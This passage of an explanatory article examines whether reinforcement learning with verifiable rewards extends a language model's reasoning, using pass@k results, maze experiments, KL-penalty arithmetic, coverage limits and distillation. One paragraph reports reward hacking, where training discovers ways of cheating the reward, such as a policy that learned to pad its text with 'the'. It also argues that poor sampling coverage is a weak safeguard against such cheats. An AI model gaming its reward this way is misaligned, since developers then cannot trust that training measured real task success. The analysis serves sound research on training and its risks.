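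These scores measure average performance on single attempts, so they don't show whether the base model could have found the same solutions. Some of the improvement on puzzles came from formatting, because the base model often put its answers inside the wrong markers and the checker rejected them.

Wu and colleagues corrected for such formatting differences and gave the models many more attempts. On puzzles that require colouring a 20-point graph, the base model solved none with one or two attempts but 90 percent with 4,096. ProRL solved 88 percent on the first attempt and all of them with eight. Someone who stopped after two attempts would have concluded that training created the ability. On another puzzle, boxnet, ProRL still led by 49 to 35 percent with 16,384 attempts. Both models were still improving slowly, so it is unclear whether more attempts would have closed the gap.

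Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner case in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mazes shown as pictures by listing moves up, down, left or right. The training mazes needed at most five moves. The table shows the percentage of test mazes each model solved.

| Moves needed | Base, 1 attempt | Trained, 1 attempt | Base, 1,024 attempts | Trained, 1,024 attempts |
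|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.3 | 74.8 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 61.1 | 69 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 29.9 | 17 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 7.6 | 0 | 100 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 41 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 14 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The base model never succeeded with five or more moves. Shen and colleagues conclude that it effectively could not produce valid paths in these cases, and that training created a new ability.

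The base model did worse than random guessing, which makes its failure weaker evidence that training added a new skill. Someone who knew that a maze needed five moves and picked each at random would be right once in 1,024 attempts on average, so with 1,024 attempts at each maze they would solve about 63 percent of them. The base model solved none, and it also did worse than such guessing on mazes of two to four moves. It may have had a systematic fault, such as giving paths of the wrong length, that training could easily correct. The trained model's success on mazes of six and seven moves is better evidence of a useful skill, since it had never trained on mazes that long. It also planned shorter routes than the base model on images of real maps, but that test didn't compare the two models over many attempts.

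During ordinary mathematics training, Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 samples. The model began solving some of them early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it could solve before. A few of the apparent gains must be luck, because a model with a success rate of one in 256 has a 37 percent chance of failing all 256 samples.

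Their stronger evidence comes from varying the training problems. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. With no correct answer to reinforce, these updates could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for answers the model had rarely tried. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered pass@256, and the higher the success rate, the larger the fall. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model may have learned something new even if its total pass@256 falls, because losses on some problems can hide gains on others.

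### Reliable steps and long chains

Training can make a long solution reachable without adding any step the base model couldn't already produce. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the solution in 0.08 percent of attempts, or about once in 1,250. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95 percent, the model will succeed 36 percent of the time. The trained model's KL divergence from the base model is then 0.2 nats per step, or 4 nats in total.

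With 100 steps, the difference is much larger. At 70 percent per step, the base model would succeed about once in three quadrillion attempts, too rarely for anyone to see. At 95 percent, the trained model would succeed about once in 170. In practice, the base model could not find this solution, even though it usually gets each individual step right.

The model can become this reliable by practising on three-step problems, which it already solves 34 percent of the time, and using the same steps in longer ones. It doesn't need to complete a 100-step solution during training. Wu and colleagues suggest something similar as one explanation for ProRL's gains on puzzles. A base model may handle the separate operations of a puzzle fairly well but rarely combine them without a mistake.

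The maze results support this only in part. A success rate of 7.6 percent on five-move mazes corresponds to about 60 percent per move. If that reliability had carried over to six-move mazes, the trained model would have solved about 4.5 percent of them on the first attempt, but it solved only 0.5 percent. Each step seems to get harder as problems get longer, so reliability on short problems is not enough to predict success on longer ones.

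Mathematical proofs are an obvious place to look for long chains of this kind. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. Settling the question would also require knowing how OpenAI trained the model and what its pretrained version would produce with a comparable number of attempts.

### What it costs to find a rare solution

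When success depends on a specific idea that the base model almost never produces, practice on easier problems may not help. The obstacle is then coverage, the probability the base model assigns to good answers. If the base model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, making success certain requires a divergence of ln(1/p) nats, but the model needs 1/p attempts on average to produce its first correct answer.

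| Chance of success under the base model | Nats to make success certain | Average attempts before the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 6.9 | 1 thousand |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 1 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 27.6 | 1 trillion |
| e^−100 | 100 | about 3 × 10^43 |

If the base model answers correctly with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average to find a correct answer. The KL divergence of a policy that keeps only the base model's correct answers grows much more slowly, as the logarithm of 1/p. Theories of coverage therefore usually compare two policies by the ratio of their probabilities instead of its logarithm. The chi-squared divergence, which uses this ratio, is 1/p − 1 for the same policy, one less than the average number of attempts.

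A program that marks answers right or wrong gives the model little to learn from until the model produces a correct answer. Under GRPO, a group with only wrong answers provides no signal, and ProRL's recipe leaves such groups out. Chen and colleagues trained their model on each problem 20 times and sampled eight answers each time, for a total of 160 per problem. If the model's success rate on a problem stayed at one in a thousand, it would have a 15 percent chance of producing a correct answer in those 160 samples. At one in a million, the chance would be 0.02 percent. Progress on other problems can raise these rates, but no setting of the KL penalty lets training reinforce an answer the model never produces.

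At commonly used settings, sampling is therefore a tighter limit than the penalty. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). With β at 0.05, a solution that the pretrained model produces once in a million attempts would appear in 99.8 percent of answers, if training found it. ProRL's β of 0.0001 would permit solutions far rarer than any run could sample. The penalty would be the tighter limit only if it were strong. With β at 1, ideal training would raise a one-in-a-million chance to less than three in a million.

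Developers can shorten the search by rewarding partial success. Shen and colleagues' model earned part of the reward for each correct move at the start of its path, so it could improve before it ever reached the exit. Someone guessing at random needs 1,024 attempts on average to find a five-move path if the only feedback is whether the whole path is right. If they learn after each attempt how many moves they got right before their first mistake, they can find the moves one at a time, averaging four guesses per move and 20 in total.

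The limits of sampling also apply to harmful strategies. Training is unlikely to discover a way of cheating the reward that the base model would try once in a trillion attempts, unless the reward improves gradually as the policy moves toward the cheat, as it did for the policy that learned to fill its text with "the". Poor coverage is a weaker safeguard than a sufficiently strong KL penalty, because better exploration and more computing power make rare cheats easier to find.

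### What the penalty changes

In theory, a KL penalty can't make a solvable problem unsolvable when the checker is accurate. The best policy multiplies the pretrained model's probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor of at least one. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k therefore cannot fall for any k or any strength of penalty. The drops that they and others measured must come from training, which learns from limited samples and uses one network for all problems.

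Experiments indicate that the KL penalty isn't the main reason the set of solvable problems shrinks. Yue and colleagues left the penalty out of their controlled runs so that it wouldn't hold the model back, and the set still shrank. On new problems from the same source as the training data, accuracy with one attempt rose from 10.2 to 28.3 percent over 450 training steps, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 69.1 to 63.9 percent. In a separate run with a penalty (β = 0.001), accuracy with one attempt was about the same as without it, but pass@128 was much lower. They don't explain why, and a single comparison is weak evidence that penalties generally make the problem worse.

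Liu and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, their model's uncertainty about the next token collapsed early in training. A penalty with β at 0.0001 slowed the collapse, as did *DAPO*'s looser limit on each update. They argue that the penalty helps most when the starting model can already reason coherently. However, they measured uncertainty, not how many problems the model could solve with many attempts.

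A model's uncertainty about the next token and the variety of its final answers can change in opposite directions. When Wu and colleagues compared ProRL with its base model, the average entropy of the next token had risen from 0.44 to 0.52 nats, but the entropy of the final answers had fallen from 1.30 to 0.66. The model worded its reasoning in more ways but reached the same answer more often. Yue and colleagues tried to restore variety by making a trained model's sampling more random until its entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's at large k.

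The source of the training examples seems to matter more than the KL penalty. Wu and colleagues trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems, one with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and the other with DAPO, which learns from the model's own attempts and has no KL penalty. On Minerva, the DAPO version solved 40.8 percent of problems with one attempt, and the supervised version solved 36.0 percent. With 256 attempts, the supervised version solved 66.9 percent, the base model 63.2 and the DAPO version 55.1. Across six benchmarks, supervised fine-tuning never reduced the number of problems solved, while DAPO reduced it on four.

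Supervised examples can show a model solutions that it would rarely find by itself. Yue and colleagues found the same advantage in distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k) they tested.

Distillation can also turn solutions that one model found through reinforcement learning into ordinary outputs of another model's base. ProRL's base model, for example, had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning. A model trained from such a base can produce those solutions with almost no divergence from it, even if a model trained only on human text would hardly ever have produced them.
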